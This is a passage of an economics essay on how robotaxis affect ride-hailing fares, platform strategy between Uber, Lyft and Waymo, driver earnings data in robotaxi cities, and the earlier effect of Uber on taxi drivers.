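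Human drivers keep the peak-hour work because the company doesn't have to pay them between peaks, but they lose that work if robotaxis become cheap enough. In this city, the six busy hours are a quarter of the day, so the company should own all 100 cars once a robotaxi costs less than $7.50 an hour.

The rule as written ignores what a car costs to run. Economists Zhen Lian and Garrett van Ryzin include it in the online appendix to Lian and van Ryzin (2025), *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing*, where the ratio is

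F ÷ (h − v)

and v is the car's running cost per hour. A car that replaces a driver saves the driver's cost but still uses electricity and tyres. The next table applies this version to the example cars, in hours per day.

| | Jaguar | Ojai (a guess) | Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per day before the car moves | $203 | $123 | $87 |
| Running cost per hour on the road | $4.70 | $4.70 | $4.00 |
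| Hours a day the last car must replace a driver | 7.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

In these figures, the car loses value with age. If a Jaguar lost value only with distance, it would cost $83 a day before it drove at all, but each hour of driving would cost more, and the last car added to the fleet would need to replace a driver for about 4.1 hours a day.

Even at the Cybercab's $87 a day, human drivers can still be cheaper for short peaks in demand. A peak that comes only on Friday and Saturday evenings might last ten hours a week, but a Cybercab bought to serve it would need nearly 22 hours of use a week to break even. Ten hours would be enough only if drivers cost about $65 an hour.

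It is unclear whether drivers would work only those ten hours. Many already work part-time, but some keep a suitable car only because they can use it for steady daytime work. If robotaxis take that work, the remaining drivers may want much more than $32 an hour. The rule also works only for a company that can send out both robotaxis and drivers, which Waymo can't do on its own app.

### Why fares might not fall

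Robotaxis can lower the cost of providing rides without lowering fares. Lian and van Ryzin studied when riders would benefit, using a model in which a fixed fleet of robotaxis and a flexible pool of drivers serve demand that varies from hour to hour. In the model, riders have no preference between the two and pay the same fare for both, and bigger apps have shorter pickup times.

One study compared four kinds of market, in which robotaxis and drivers either share one dispatch system or use separate ones, and the robotaxis belong either to one company or to many competing ones. Fares were certain to fall only when robotaxis and drivers shared a dispatch system. With separate systems and a single robotaxi owner, fares could end up higher than before robotaxis existed.

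This happens because driver-served rides get less efficient. In the model, the fare has to satisfy

fare per hour of riding = hourly earnings drivers require ÷ share of their time spent carrying passengers

If drivers require $30 an hour and carry passengers 60 percent of the time, the fare is $50 per hour of riding. If a separate robotaxi app then takes some of their riders, some drivers quit, and the remaining ones are farther apart and spend longer driving to pickups. If they carry passengers only half the time, the fare has to rise to $60. The robotaxi owner can then charge more too, because its only competition has become more expensive.

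Lian and van Ryzin's example uses New York's ride-hailing demand from June 2019, 25-minute rides and robotaxis costing $180,000 over three years. The riders' gain in the table is the change in rider surplus, the most that riders would have paid minus what they did pay.

| Market | Fare for a 25-minute ride | Riders' gain compared with drivers only | Robotaxi owners' profit per hour | Average number of drivers |
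|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers only | | | | 13,231 |
| Shared dispatch, competing owners | $4.94 | +9.7% | $0 | 1,500 |
| Separate apps, competing owners | $4.96 | +9.4% | $0 | 1,194 |
| Shared dispatch, one owner | $7.90 | +4.1% | $47,805 | 2,715 |
| Separate apps, one owner | $11.57 | −4.4% | $113,804 | 553 |

The fares are unrealistically low because the model includes only a robotaxi's purchase price, fuel and maintenance, and leaves out insurance, depots and remote staff. The differences between the rows are therefore more useful than the fares themselves. When many companies compete, it makes little difference whether robotaxis and drivers share an app. When one company owns all the robotaxis, it earns more than twice as much by keeping them on its own app, and riders are worse off than they would be without robotaxis.

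The last part of that result depends on drivers having good alternatives. In a second run, Lian and van Ryzin assumed that pay has to rise four times as steeply to attract each extra driver. Robotaxis then replaced drivers who had been expensive to recruit, and riders gained 7 percent even with a single owner on a separate app, compared with 12 percent under shared dispatch. The owner still preferred its own app, where it earned about $121,000 an hour, compared with $68,000 under shared dispatch.

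Robotaxis always leave drivers worse off when the two are on separate apps, but they can help drivers on a shared app, particularly in thin markets. Lian and van Ryzin give the example of a place with 500 requests an hour, where drivers alone can't cover their costs because pickups take too long. Adding five or ten robotaxis to the same dispatch system shortens pickups enough for drivers to work there too.

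Competition between robotaxi companies, unlike cheaper cars, removes the single owner's power over fares. San Francisco currently most resembles the bottom row of the table, since Waymo has its own app, few robotaxi rivals and fares above Uber's. The match is loose because Waymo's riders, unlike riders in the model, clearly care which car they get, and Waymo has too few cars to have reduced the number of Uber drivers as sharply as the model's monopolist does.

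### A platform that responds

In Lian and van Ryzin's model, ride-hailing fares just cover what drivers need, and no ride-hailing company takes a fee or plans a response to the robotaxis. *Evolution of Ride Services*, by Noh, Tunca and Xu, models the platform as a competitor, and its results are much better for Uber. In many cases in larger markets, the platform had more riders, higher profits, shorter waits and higher prices than the robotaxi company, even when the platform's costs were higher.

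Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026), an article from the university where Tunca and Xu teach, gives two reasons for Uber's advantage. A platform can change its supply quickly, since taking a smaller commission brings out more drivers, whereas a robotaxi company has to buy cars. A platform also loses less in a price war. Lower fares reduce Uber's revenue, but a robotaxi company may not recover what it has already spent on its cars.

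According to Tunca, a robotaxi company entering a market sets low fares to attract riders, and Uber and Lyft match or undercut them. The low fares draw people away from other transport, so waits get longer, and both the robotaxi company and its ride-hailing rivals earn less. Noh and colleagues found that a robotaxi company's entry can even reduce the total number of vehicles on the road. Robotaxis can leave society as a whole worse off if riders are impatient and the robotaxis are expensive.

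Tunca and Xu say the platform has the advantage unless robotaxis are much cheaper to provide, and they don't think that is true yet. But the Jaguar in the example already saves about a quarter of the cost of a human-driven mile, and the Ojai would save nearly half if the guess about its price is right, so Waymo may be a lot closer to gaining the advantage than today's fares suggest.

The sunk-cost argument is the least convincing part. In a price war, it would make sense for Waymo to keep running a Jaguar it has already bought at any fare above about $7.60, the extra cost of each ride. A human driver who grosses $15.78 a trip would look for other work long before fares fell that low. Waymo's shareholders would lose a lot of money, but Uber could lose its drivers before Waymo had reason to take its cars off the road.

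Tunca also cites Cruise as a warning about sunk investment, but Cruise's trouble began with a crash and the loss of its permits, not a price war with Uber.

In Obi's winter survey of San Francisco, Uber's cars arrived sooner than Waymo's, as the model predicts. Uber was also cheaper, which contradicts the model. Waymo can still fill its small fleet without cutting fares, so the price war that Tunca describes hasn't started there.

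Fleet size also affects where a company should compete. Chen and Geroliminis (2026), in *Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets*, modelled two ride-hailing companies dividing their cars between two regions. The smaller company tended to put its cars in one region, and served both only once its share of the cars passed a threshold. When the companies were closer in size, together they served more riders and made more profit. Waymo's limited operating areas probably have more to do with mapping and safety, but a small newcomer would have a commercial reason to stay in one part of town even if its software worked everywhere.

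### When the platform has robotaxis of its own

Uber and Lyft could also add robotaxis to their existing apps. This was once Uber's main plan. In 2017 it agreed to buy 24,000 self-driving cars from Volvo, and in 2018 it spent $457 million developing the technology, according to Siddiq and Taylor's *Ride-hailing Platforms*. It sold its self-driving division in 2020.

Siddiq and Taylor modelled two platforms that compete for the same riders and the same drivers. A platform first decides how many robotaxis to buy, then both set their fares and wages. Whether the platforms gain depends on the price of the cars and on who owns them. The published version of *Ride-Hailing Platforms* gives these conditions:

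| | Platforms own the robotaxis | Individuals own the robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis reduce platforms' profits | if the cars are expensive | if the cars are cheap |
| Robotaxis make riders and drivers, taken together, worse off | if the cars are expensive | if the cars are expensive |
| Robotaxis make society worse off | if the cars are expensive | never |

A likely reason for the result in the first cell is that each platform buys cars to take riders from the other, and when cars are expensive, the savings on wages don't make up for the lower fares. When cars are cheap and anyone can buy them, owners probably put so many on both apps that competition passes the savings on to riders.

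An earlier working version of the paper had the more surprising result that a platform can benefit when its rival gets robotaxis. The rival hires fewer drivers, so drivers become cheaper for everyone else. But the rival will probably also cut its fares, so whether the platform benefits depends on whether drivers respond more to wages than riders do to prices. This is mildly encouraging for Lyft, which has less money than Uber to spend on cars.

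These results apply to a platform that buys or leases its own cars, or one whose partner shares its goals, but not to Waymo. Siddiq and Taylor noted that a fleet owner with its own market power would need a different model, and at the time no such company existed.

Another problem for a platform with both cars and drivers is that drivers can anticipate its robotaxi purchases. Castro and Frazelle (2024), in *Getting Out of Your Own Way*, modelled a platform that sets drivers' pay and chooses the size of its own robotaxi fleet. They found that raising pay can leave the platform with fewer drivers, because higher pay makes robotaxis a better buy. The platform then gets more robotaxis, drivers get fewer rides, and some stop working. The platform can also lose by keeping the option to buy more cars after it sees how many drivers turn up, presumably because drivers expect it to use that option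 and fewer turn up.

The platform would therefore do better if it could credibly promise not to buy more cars, but that is hard for a company that presents its robotaxi plans to investors every quarter. The problem lasts only until robotaxis are cheap enough to replace the drivers entirely.

Freund, Lobel and Zhao looked at the same conflict from the car owner's side in *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms*. They compared four arrangements: an open platform where a robotaxi supplier and independent drivers both bring cars, a robotaxi-only service, a platform that leases robotaxis, and a single company that does everything. In every arrangement with human drivers, the robotaxis risked being underused. Drivers leave if they don't get enough rides, so a platform that needs them when demand is high has to give them some of the rides when demand is low, even if robotaxis could take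 those rides.

This conflicts with the fleet-size rule, which would dispatch robotaxis first and leave drivers only the excess demand. If drivers won't stay for the excess alone, the robotaxis lose some of the steady work that was supposed to pay for them. On an open platform, the robotaxi supplier bears this cost and will respond by supplying fewer cars. Freund and his co-authors found that the loss compared with a single company can be arbitrarily large. They propose a contract in which the platform promises to keep the robotaxis in use for a certain amount of time, which makes the open platform more efficient than either a robotaxi-only service or leasing.

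Some research suggests that drivers don't have to lose when platforms add robotaxis. Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Workers When Workers Are Strategic*, modelled drivers who choose whether to work and where to wait. Robotaxis replace some of them, but the platform can also place its cars so that drivers have less reason to crowd into the same profitable spots. In some settings, this second effect led the platform to hire more drivers at higher effective pay. Which effect is larger depends on how much the cars cost and whether the dispatch system favours robotaxis. *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Ride-Hailing Platforms with Strategic Human Drivers* (2024) found that sending robotaxis first isn't always best for the platform.

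All of these models assume that robotaxis can operate everywhere human drivers do. If robotaxis can't use freeways, there is work for drivers at all hours, not just at peak times.

### Waymo and Uber part ways

Waymo's cars are available only on its own app in California and only on Uber's in Austin and Atlanta. In Phoenix, riders could use either app until mid-2026, when Waymo's cars left Uber's app after three years (Popa (2026), in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix*).

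In July Waymo told Uber that it would launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). Uber will then lose its exclusive rights to Waymo's cars in the two cities and be free to offer other companies' robotaxis there. The contract runs until May 2028 (Huang, 2026, *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies*), and Uber plans to keep listing Waymo's cars until then (EconoTimes, 2026, *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028*). For about four months, people in Austin may therefore be able to order the same car from two competing apps.

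Uber's share price fell more than 4 percent on the news. The rides themselves were too few to explain the fall. Waymo had a little over 500 cars in the two cities in September, which at 23 rides a day each would provide about 4.2 million rides a year, or one in every 4,000 trips on Uber. Investors were presumably worried about what happens when there are 50,000 such cars.

The two companies had also been quarrelling about the service. IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, lists some of the complaints. Waymo was unhappy with how Uber routed and cleaned the cars, and people familiar with the dispute blamed Uber's routing for a group of Waymo's cars getting lost in Atlanta in May. Uber complained about limits on how it could deploy the cars, and wrote to Waymo about cars passing stopped school buses.

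Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called ordering a Waymo through Uber a "crapshoot", because riders can't be sure of getting one (Slashdot, *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly*, 2026). That uncertainty is useful to Uber, which can send whichever car is nearest, but it is a serious problem for Waymo, because riders who will pay extra for a driverless car have no reason to pay extra for a chance of one. At San Francisco's average fares in the winter of 2025–26, that premium would be worth about $47 a day for a car giving 21 rides.

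### What a platform is worth to a fleet owner

Uber and Waymo haven't published the terms of their deal, but the worked example shows how much a commission could reduce a fleet owner's earnings. If Uber charged the owner the 22 percent it keeps from an average fare, it would take $3.96 from an $18 ride, or $83 a day from a car giving 21 rides. The example Jaguar would make $18 a day on Uber's app instead of $101 on its owner's, and an Ojai would make $98 instead of $181.

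Uber is worth its fee only if it keeps the cars busier. If a car drives the same distance each day however many rides it gives, the owner breaks even on the choice when

rides per day through the platform = rides per day on its own app ÷ (1 − fee rate)

If a platform takes 22 percent of fares, a car must give 27 rides a day instead of 21 to bring its owner the same revenue. Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, where riders book through Uber, gave about 23 a day in late 2025, roughly the same as in California, where riders use Waymo's own app. A platform would have to be much better than the owner's app at finding riders to add the other four, and a car may not have time for that many rides.

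A newcomer with 50 cars and a little-known app might get eight rides a day from each car. Uber would need to provide only a little over ten rides a day per car to be worth its fee, which it could probably do in the first week. In the worked example, a Jaguar that cruises between passengers breaks even at about 15 rides a day, so without a platform the newcomer would lose money on every car while it built up a customer base.

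A fleet owner has good reason to join a platform when entering a city and to leave once it has enough cars and customers. Waymo is doing something similar in Atlanta and Austin, which it entered through Uber. It will leave the platform after about three years, with a few hundred cars in each city and a brand that people there already know.

### Uber's other suppliers, and Lyft's

Uber's answer is to work with many suppliers. Uber (2026) counted more than 25 robotaxi developers as partners and said it already provided "millions of autonomous trips per year". Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta probably account for a large part of those trips. The number of partners is also a poor guide to how many have software as good as Waymo's. Uber needs at least two or three such suppliers in each city to bargain effectively, and it doesn't have them yet in most of the United States.

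Uber is also spending money on cars again. In July 2025 it announced a plan to add at least 20,000 Lucid electric SUVs with Nuro's driving software to its app over six years. Uber or its fleet partners would own the cars, and Uber agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid. After Uber and Waymo split in Phoenix, Washenko (2026) suggested in *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix* that Uber might start relying on its own robotaxis instead of outside partners.

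If Uber owned its cars, it would bear a cost it has always left to drivers. If 20,000 cars each cost as much to keep as the example Ojai, they would cost Uber about $2.5 million a day, or some $225 million a quarter, even if they gave no rides. Uber can afford that, since its operating income was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its bad quarters would start to look more like those of a car rental company. Handing the cars to fleet partners moves the cost off Uber's books, but the partners will want guaranteed rides in return, which is the usage commitment that Freund and his co-authors recommend.

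Lyft has tried to earn money from robotaxis it doesn't control. In Nashville it cleans, charges and repairs Waymo's cars at its own depot. Under the deal, announced in September 2025, riders were to order through Waymo's app first and Lyft's later. Lyft earns money from this work even if riders never open its app, though cleaning cars is a much less attractive business than taking a fifth of every fare. In 2025 Lyft also added May Mobility's self-driving minivans in Atlanta, with a safety operator aboard, and agreed to bring Baidu's cars to its app in Europe.

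A more distant possibility is that ordinary people own the cars. *Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (Wang, Zhang and Ma, 2026) models a platform that rents private self-driving cars while their owners aren't using them. Private cars are in use only about 10 percent of the time, so the supply could be very large, and the owners have already paid for the cars. This would give a platform almost as much flexibility as having drivers.

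An owner who lends a car to a robotaxi network but takes it to work at eight needs it just when other commuters want rides. Wang and colleagues found that the arrangement works best when owners and passengers travel at different times, owners don't require the car back long before they need it, and the cars don't have to drive far to reach passengers. In Chicago, downtown had plenty of demand, and some outlying areas got good service because fewer people there were competing for cars. Using privately owned cars could suit Uber very well, but it could suit Tesla better, since Tesla sells the cars and plans to run the network itself.

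### Who keeps the customer

One advantage of a driver platform is coverage. Uber operated in more than 15,000 cities in 2024, while Waymo serves parts of about 15 American metropolitan areas. Travelers need an app that works where they land. Uber can also send a driver when robotaxis stop running. Waymo's freeway bans and its storm closures in Atlanta pushed its riders to look for another car, but riders on a shared app would hardly have noticed the interruption.

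The Eno Center for Transportation's Lyft-funded study, *Executive Summary Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026), makes the same case in more detail. Robotaxis would serve the steady demand, drivers would serve the peaks, and a coordinated system would cut empty miles. This applies the fleet-size rule to a whole city and is right about cost, but that doesn't mean Waymo should agree to it. In Lian and van Ryzin's example, the arrangement that was better for riders and drivers cost the single robotaxi owner more than half its profit.

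Alphabet can set up its own app to compete with Uber and Lyft, which an individual driver can't do. Riders can install a second app in a minute and keep both, as the early Waymo riders in YipitData's sample did, so Uber's customer list doesn't lock them in. The Christensen Institute, a think tank that studies disruptive technology, has argued that Uber and Lyft can easily adapt by replacing human drivers with self-driving cars, but that would be true if robotaxi companies were as small and numerous as drivers.

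A strong fleet owner needs Uber less in each city as its fleet grows, because a larger fleet has shorter pickups and can serve more of the peak alone. The owner also keeps the premium that some riders will pay for a driverless car. Waymo has a fairly strong case for leaving Uber. Its cars in California were already giving 21 to 24 rides a day each without Uber, and in September about seven in eight of its cars were outside Austin and Atlanta.

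The case for operating without a platform like Uber is much weaker for robotaxi companies other than Waymo. If several companies reach Waymo's standard, most of them will enter cities where riders already have Uber and Waymo on their phones, and they will need help finding passengers. Uber could then make them compete for its riders and keep a good share of the fare. If only Waymo succeeds, Uber will be left with the rides that Waymo doesn't want. Platform fees are already under pressure in some robotaxi cities. In Atlanta, the fee rate fell from 18.4 to 13.1 percent, according to Gridwise.

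Uber and Waymo have both asked legislators for rules that would favour them. In New Jersey, Uber proposed that during a three-year pilot, human drivers should give at least 85 percent of the rides on any platform that offers robotaxis, according to IT之家. Waymo's app has no human drivers, so Waymo would have to hire some or join Uber to comply. Waymo supported high licence fees for new robotaxi operators, which its parent, Alphabet, could easily pay but many of the smaller companies that Uber is counting on could not.

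## What has happened to drivers, platforms and taxis where robotaxis run

Waymo now takes about one in every six or seven dollars spent on ride-hailing in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Some of that money would otherwise have gone to Uber, Lyft and their drivers. That amount is hard to estimate because Uber and Lyft have cut their fees in robotaxi cities, and a lot else changed while Waymo was growing.

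### Waymo's share of ride-hailing spending

Uber, Lyft and Waymo don't publish comparable figures for each city, so market share estimates come from firms that sample what people buy. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* uses card payments. YipitData uses emailed receipts from more than a million American accounts a month, according to *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from the venture capital firm Bond.

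| Date | City | Waymo's share of spending | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | San Francisco | about 1% | Card payments |
| Early January 2025 | San Francisco | over 14% | Card payments |
| April 2025 | San Francisco, Waymo's operating area only | 27% | Emailed receipts |
| June 2026 | San Francisco | 15% | Emailed receipts |
| June 2026 | Los Angeles | 15% | Emailed receipts |
| June 2026 | Phoenix | 16% | Emailed receipts |

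The 27 and 15 percent shares for San Francisco cover different areas, so the drop doesn't mean that Waymo lost nearly half its customers. The 27 percent in Bond's chart counts only rides inside the "San Francisco Operating Zone", the area Waymo served at the time. Waymo has since spread far into the suburbs, and by September 2026 it covered over 330 square miles, about seven times the size of the city. Darth Sahara (2026), who reports Business Insider's June 2026 shares for a Russian technology site in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, also warns that the area measured changed as Waymo's zones grew.

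Arithmetic supports that explanation. Even if Waymo's San Francisco bookings had not grown at all after April 2025, its rivals' bookings would have had to more than double to push its share down to 15 percent. Waymo's rides across California actually rose from 541,000 in December 2024 to about 1.35 million in June 2026. Adding suburbs easily explains the fall. If the old zone now accounts for 40 percent of bookings in the enlarged one, Waymo could still have 27 percent there and 7 percent in the rest, for an overall share of 15 percent.

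The choice of area matters even more in Los Angeles, where Waymo serves only a small part of the county. A reader commenting on Platform Aeronaut calculated that Waymo had 20.5 percent of the San Francisco market but only 2.5 percent in Los Angeles. This is weak evidence, but a gap that large between the zone and the whole city is believable. The choice of area probably also explains much of the difference between Earnest Analytics' figure of 14 percent for January 2025, which covers a market, and YipitData's 27 percent three months later, which covers a zone.

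These are all shares of spending. Waymo usually charges more than Uber or Lyft, so its share of rides is a bit lower. If its average fare is 20 percent higher than everyone else's, a 15 percent share of spending works out to about 13 percent of rides.

Uber's share of San Francisco ride-hailing spending fell from 63 percent at the end of 2023 to under 55 percent in January 2025, and Lyft's fell from 35 to 31 percent. Earnest Analytics concludes that Waymo took its share mostly from Uber. But Uber lost about an eighth of its share and Lyft about a ninth, so Waymo seems to have drawn riders from both fairly evenly relative to their size. By April 2025, Waymo had overtaken Lyft within Waymo's service area, while Uber still had more than half of the market there, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US*.

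Uber and Lyft can lose market share without losing rides. They would have lost 15 percent of their business in these cities if Waymo's 15 percent share had all come from them, and nothing if it were all new spending. In the second case, total spending would be about 18 percent higher than without robotaxis. The real loss is presumably somewhere in between, since people who ride in robotaxis seem to ride more overall.

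### What drivers' records show

The most detailed evidence on pay comes from drivers who use Gridwise's app. Gridwise (2026) compared five robotaxi markets (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with the whole country, using records from 2024 through 2025. The company's full data set covers more than 800 million trips. The pay figures exclude tips.

| Change from late 2024 to late 2025 | Robotaxi cities | Nationwide |
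|---|---|---|
| Trips per hour | −5.3% | −2.6% |
| Share of time spent with a passenger | −2.5% | −2.1% |
| Gross pay per hour | Los Angeles −3.7%, San Francisco −1.7%, Phoenix −0.4% | +1.8% |

The hourly pay figures for each city come from *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*, a summary on The Rideshare Guy, a site for drivers. At the national average of about one and a half trips an hour, a fall of 5.3 percent is one trip fewer every 12 or 13 hours. About half of that fall happened everywhere, so the part specific to robotaxi cities is roughly one trip in 24 hours of driving. That would annoy a full-time driver, but someone who drives only on Saturdays would barely notice it.

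The first two rows suggest that trips got longer in the robotaxi cities. A driver's time with passengers is the number of trips multiplied by their average duration, so if trips per hour fell 5.3 percent and time with passengers fell only 2.5 percent, the average trip took about 3 percent longer. Nationwide it lengthened by only half a percent. Robotaxis could well be taking the short trips in the middle of town and leaving drivers the longer ones, which go beyond the operating area or use a freeway. Quartz reports that pay per trip rose in most of the robotaxi cities, which is consistent with longer trips. The calculation assumes that both rows are percentage changes, and small errors in either would change the result.

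Trips per hour fell faster than the national rate in four of the five markets, and by nearly 10 percent in Los Angeles. Quartz wrote that drivers in every robotaxi city were spending more of their shifts waiting, but The Rideshare Guy reported that the share of time spent with passengers rose slightly in Austin and Phoenix.

### How platforms can protect pay by giving up fees

A driver's hourly pay is

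hourly pay = trips per hour × pay per trip

If trips per hour fall by 5.3 percent, pay per trip has to rise by 5.6 percent to keep hourly pay the same. On the average trip, which pays drivers $15.78, that is 88 cents. The platform can cover the 88 cents by charging riders more, which would send some of them to Waymo, or by keeping less of the fare.

Uber and Lyft have a good reason to keep a smaller share of each fare. Short waits are one of the main advantages that human ride-hailing still has over Waymo, and the platforms need drivers to keep waits short.

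Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* suggests something like this happened. It tracks platform fee rates from the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026.

| Area | Change in platform fee rate over two years |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | −46.3% (from 19.0% to 10.2% of the fare) |
| Atlanta | −28.7% (from 18.4% to 13.1%) |
| Austin | −18.4% |
| Phoenix | −12.9% |
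| Los Angeles | −3.3% |
| Five cities together | −17.6% |
| Rest of the country | +6.9% |

In dollars, the median fee in the robotaxi cities fell from $2.61 to $2.25 a trip. Elsewhere it rose 19.2 percent to $3.54.

San Francisco is the clearest case. The median rider paid $16.95 in both years, but the platform's fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64, which left $1.46 more of each fare for the driver and other costs. Drivers there earned 16 percent more per quarter. An extra $1.46 would be a 16 percent raise for a driver who had been getting $9.13 a trip, or 54 percent of the fare, which is within the usual range of just under half to a little over three fifths. But quarterly earnings also depend on the number of trips, so the two figures may agree partly by chance.

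The extra money has come mostly as bonuses. In the robotaxi cities, bonus pay rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip while other incentives fell from $0.41 to $0.18, a net gain of 70 cents. A platform can withdraw a bonus much more easily than cut the base rate, and Quartz reports that hourly base pay fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco in late 2025. A driver who misses the bonuses could therefore be worse off even in a city where the average driver is not.

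In Los Angeles, the platforms barely cut their fees. In *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, Tidmarsh (2026) reports an October analysis by Gridwise, which found that drivers there have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. This is what we would expect if fee cuts protect drivers' pay, but two cities are hardly enough to establish that.

Uber's fee cut in San Francisco is more than four times the 34 cents of operating income it makes on an average trip. It can sustain that in one city for years, but similar cuts in every American city would probably eliminate most of its profit from American rides.

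### Why comparing cities can't prove the cause

Gridwise says plainly that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from everything else. The gap in trips per hour is

(−5.3) − (−2.6) = −2.7 percentage points

and all of it belongs to robotaxis only if drivers in the five cities would otherwise have followed the national trend. Robotaxi companies didn't choose those cities at random. They went to places with mild weather, dense centres and riders who like new technology, and these places differ from the rest of the country in other ways too.

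Competition with Waymo doesn't easily explain why the platform fee rate in Atlanta fell by more than a quarter, because riders there order Waymo's cars through Uber. Uber may have needed to lower its fees to compensate drivers for the trips that its robotaxis took. Or something unrelated to robotaxis, such as competition with Lyft, may have pushed fees down.

The benchmark also changed. Premium rides, which earn platforms more, grew nationwide from 14.0 to 20.1 percent of Uber's trips over the two years and from 6.1 to 8.8 percent of Lyft's, according to Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft*. If people in San Francisco who would have ordered a premium Uber took a Waymo instead, Uber's fees there would look low by comparison even though it had given nothing up. Robotaxis would still have caused that difference, but the money wouldn't have gone to drivers. California also lowered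 the insurance cover that platforms must carry, which freed up part of each fare in San Francisco and Los Angeles independently of Waymo.

San Francisco's 16 percent raise also seems at odds with the 1.7 percent fall in hourly pay there in late 2025. The difference is partly due to timing, because driver pay jumped in 2026. Nationwide, gross pay per working hour was 7.3 percent higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, so part of San Francisco's raise reflects a national increase. Drivers there may also have worked longer hours, which would raise their quarterly earnings but not their hourly rate.

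The average can also rise because low-paid drivers leave. Suppose five drivers earn $2,000 a quarter and five earn $6,000, for an average of $4,000. If two of the low earners quit, the average rises 12.5 percent to $4,500, although nobody got a raise and total earnings fell. Gridwise's data come from people who are still driving and using its app, so drivers who quit in 2025 drop out of the figures.

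Economic trouble in Los Angeles could reduce trips per driver even without competition from Waymo. In the same 2026 USC Schaeffer Center survey that found only 5 percent of county residents using driverless rides, people working in entertainment described financial strain and fear of losing their jobs. People with less money take fewer rides, and some of them start driving for Uber.

A better study would compare two neighboring suburbs within one city, one of which Waymo has newly entered, looking at drivers' trips, hours and pay in each before and after the opening. Darth Sahara points out that public data don't cover all of these for the same area, so for now only Uber, Lyft or a company like Gridwise could do this study.

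### What drivers say, and what they want

Drivers describe larger losses than Gridwise measures. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* reports this gap in Austin. The site argues that drivers' impressions matter even if they are wrong. Those impressions may affect how many people keep driving, but they are weak evidence of what drivers earn.

A drivers' union in Atlanta says its members have had lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo began service there in June 2025, according to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026). Liza Ramsey of the union said it had no hard data on the decline. She relied on the many complaints she had heard and on pay screenshots that drivers post in a group chat. Atlanta was not among the three cities where Gridwise found falling hourly pay in late 2025. The screenshots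 may exaggerate the decline, because drivers are more likely to post them after a bad week, but a citywide average could hide losses among drivers who work in the centre, where the robotaxis are.

The union wants to keep robotaxis from picking up passengers at Atlanta's airport, one of the most dependable sources of long rides. It also proposes a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to retrain drivers. Waymo had a little over 200 cars in Atlanta in September. At 23 rides a day each, the fee would raise between $840,000 and $1.7 million a year. Those cars do the work of about 380 people driving eight hours a day, so the fee would provide roughly $2,200 to $4,400 a year for each full-time job. That would pay for a short course but wouldn't replace much income.

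### Uber's results in 2026

Uber's accounts show none of this. Its trips in the third quarter of 2026 were up 16 percent on a year earlier, its gross bookings up 20 percent and its operating income up 30 percent, according to secwatch.observer. These totals include food and grocery deliveries. Ride bookings grew 18 percent and delivery bookings 22 percent, and the two businesses are now nearly the same size (Szumski (2026), in *Uber Earnings*). Uber's monthly users grew 14 percent to 215 million, so nearly all the growth in trips came from more customers.

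Robotaxis are far too few to affect totals of this size. Uber expects to have 700 on its app by the end of 2026. At 23 rides a day each, they would provide about 16,000 of the roughly 45 million trips Uber handles daily, or one in 2,800. Competition from outside the app is small too. To take one percentage point off Uber's growth in trips, robotaxis would have had to replace about 35 million Uber trips in the quarter. Waymo gave about 7.5 million rides that quarter, across all apps and cities.

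Investment bank Jefferies made a similar argument to investors, estimating that even a million Waymo rides a week would be only 1.2 percent of American ride-hailing, according to The Rideshare Guy. On the same basis, Waymo's current total of just under 600,000 a week would be about 0.7 percent. The calculation is reasonable for the country as a whole, but drivers in San Francisco compete for rides in a city where Waymo's share is about twenty times higher, and Uber's growth in other countries does not help them.

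Abroad, Uber's more immediate problem is a shortage of drivers, partly because fuel is expensive. Szumski thinks that continued shortages could force Uber to add robotaxis faster than is good for its finances. Robotaxis there would fill gaps that drivers had left, so displacement would be much less of an issue, and petrol prices wouldn't affect an electric fleet.

### What Uber did to taxis

American taxi drivers have already faced competition from ride-hailing apps. About 200,000 people worked in the taxi and limousine industry from 2008 to 2013. That category later included ride-hailing drivers, and its total reached 800,000 by 2016 and more than 1.2 million by 2019, according to NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment*. That page summarises *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024), which used tax records to track who entered and left the industry.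 New entrants were increasingly likely to combine driving with another job.

Existing taxi drivers did worse. Abraham and colleagues found that low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to leave the trade once ride-hailing reached their city, while high earners mostly stayed. Both groups lost earnings in cities that didn't limit the number of taxis, but the losses were smaller or absent in more heavily regulated cities. In 2018, economists Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey compared cities that Uber entered at different times and estimated that taxi drivers' earnings fell by up to 10 percent relative to places it had not yet reached.

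Drivers were financially safer in cities that restricted taxis, even though those cities had the most to lose, probably because licence owners absorbed much of the loss. Where licences are scarce, drivers pay a high rent to use one, and when riders leave, fleets have to lower that rent to keep their drivers.

A licence, called a medallion in New York, is worth the rent its owner expects to collect from now on:

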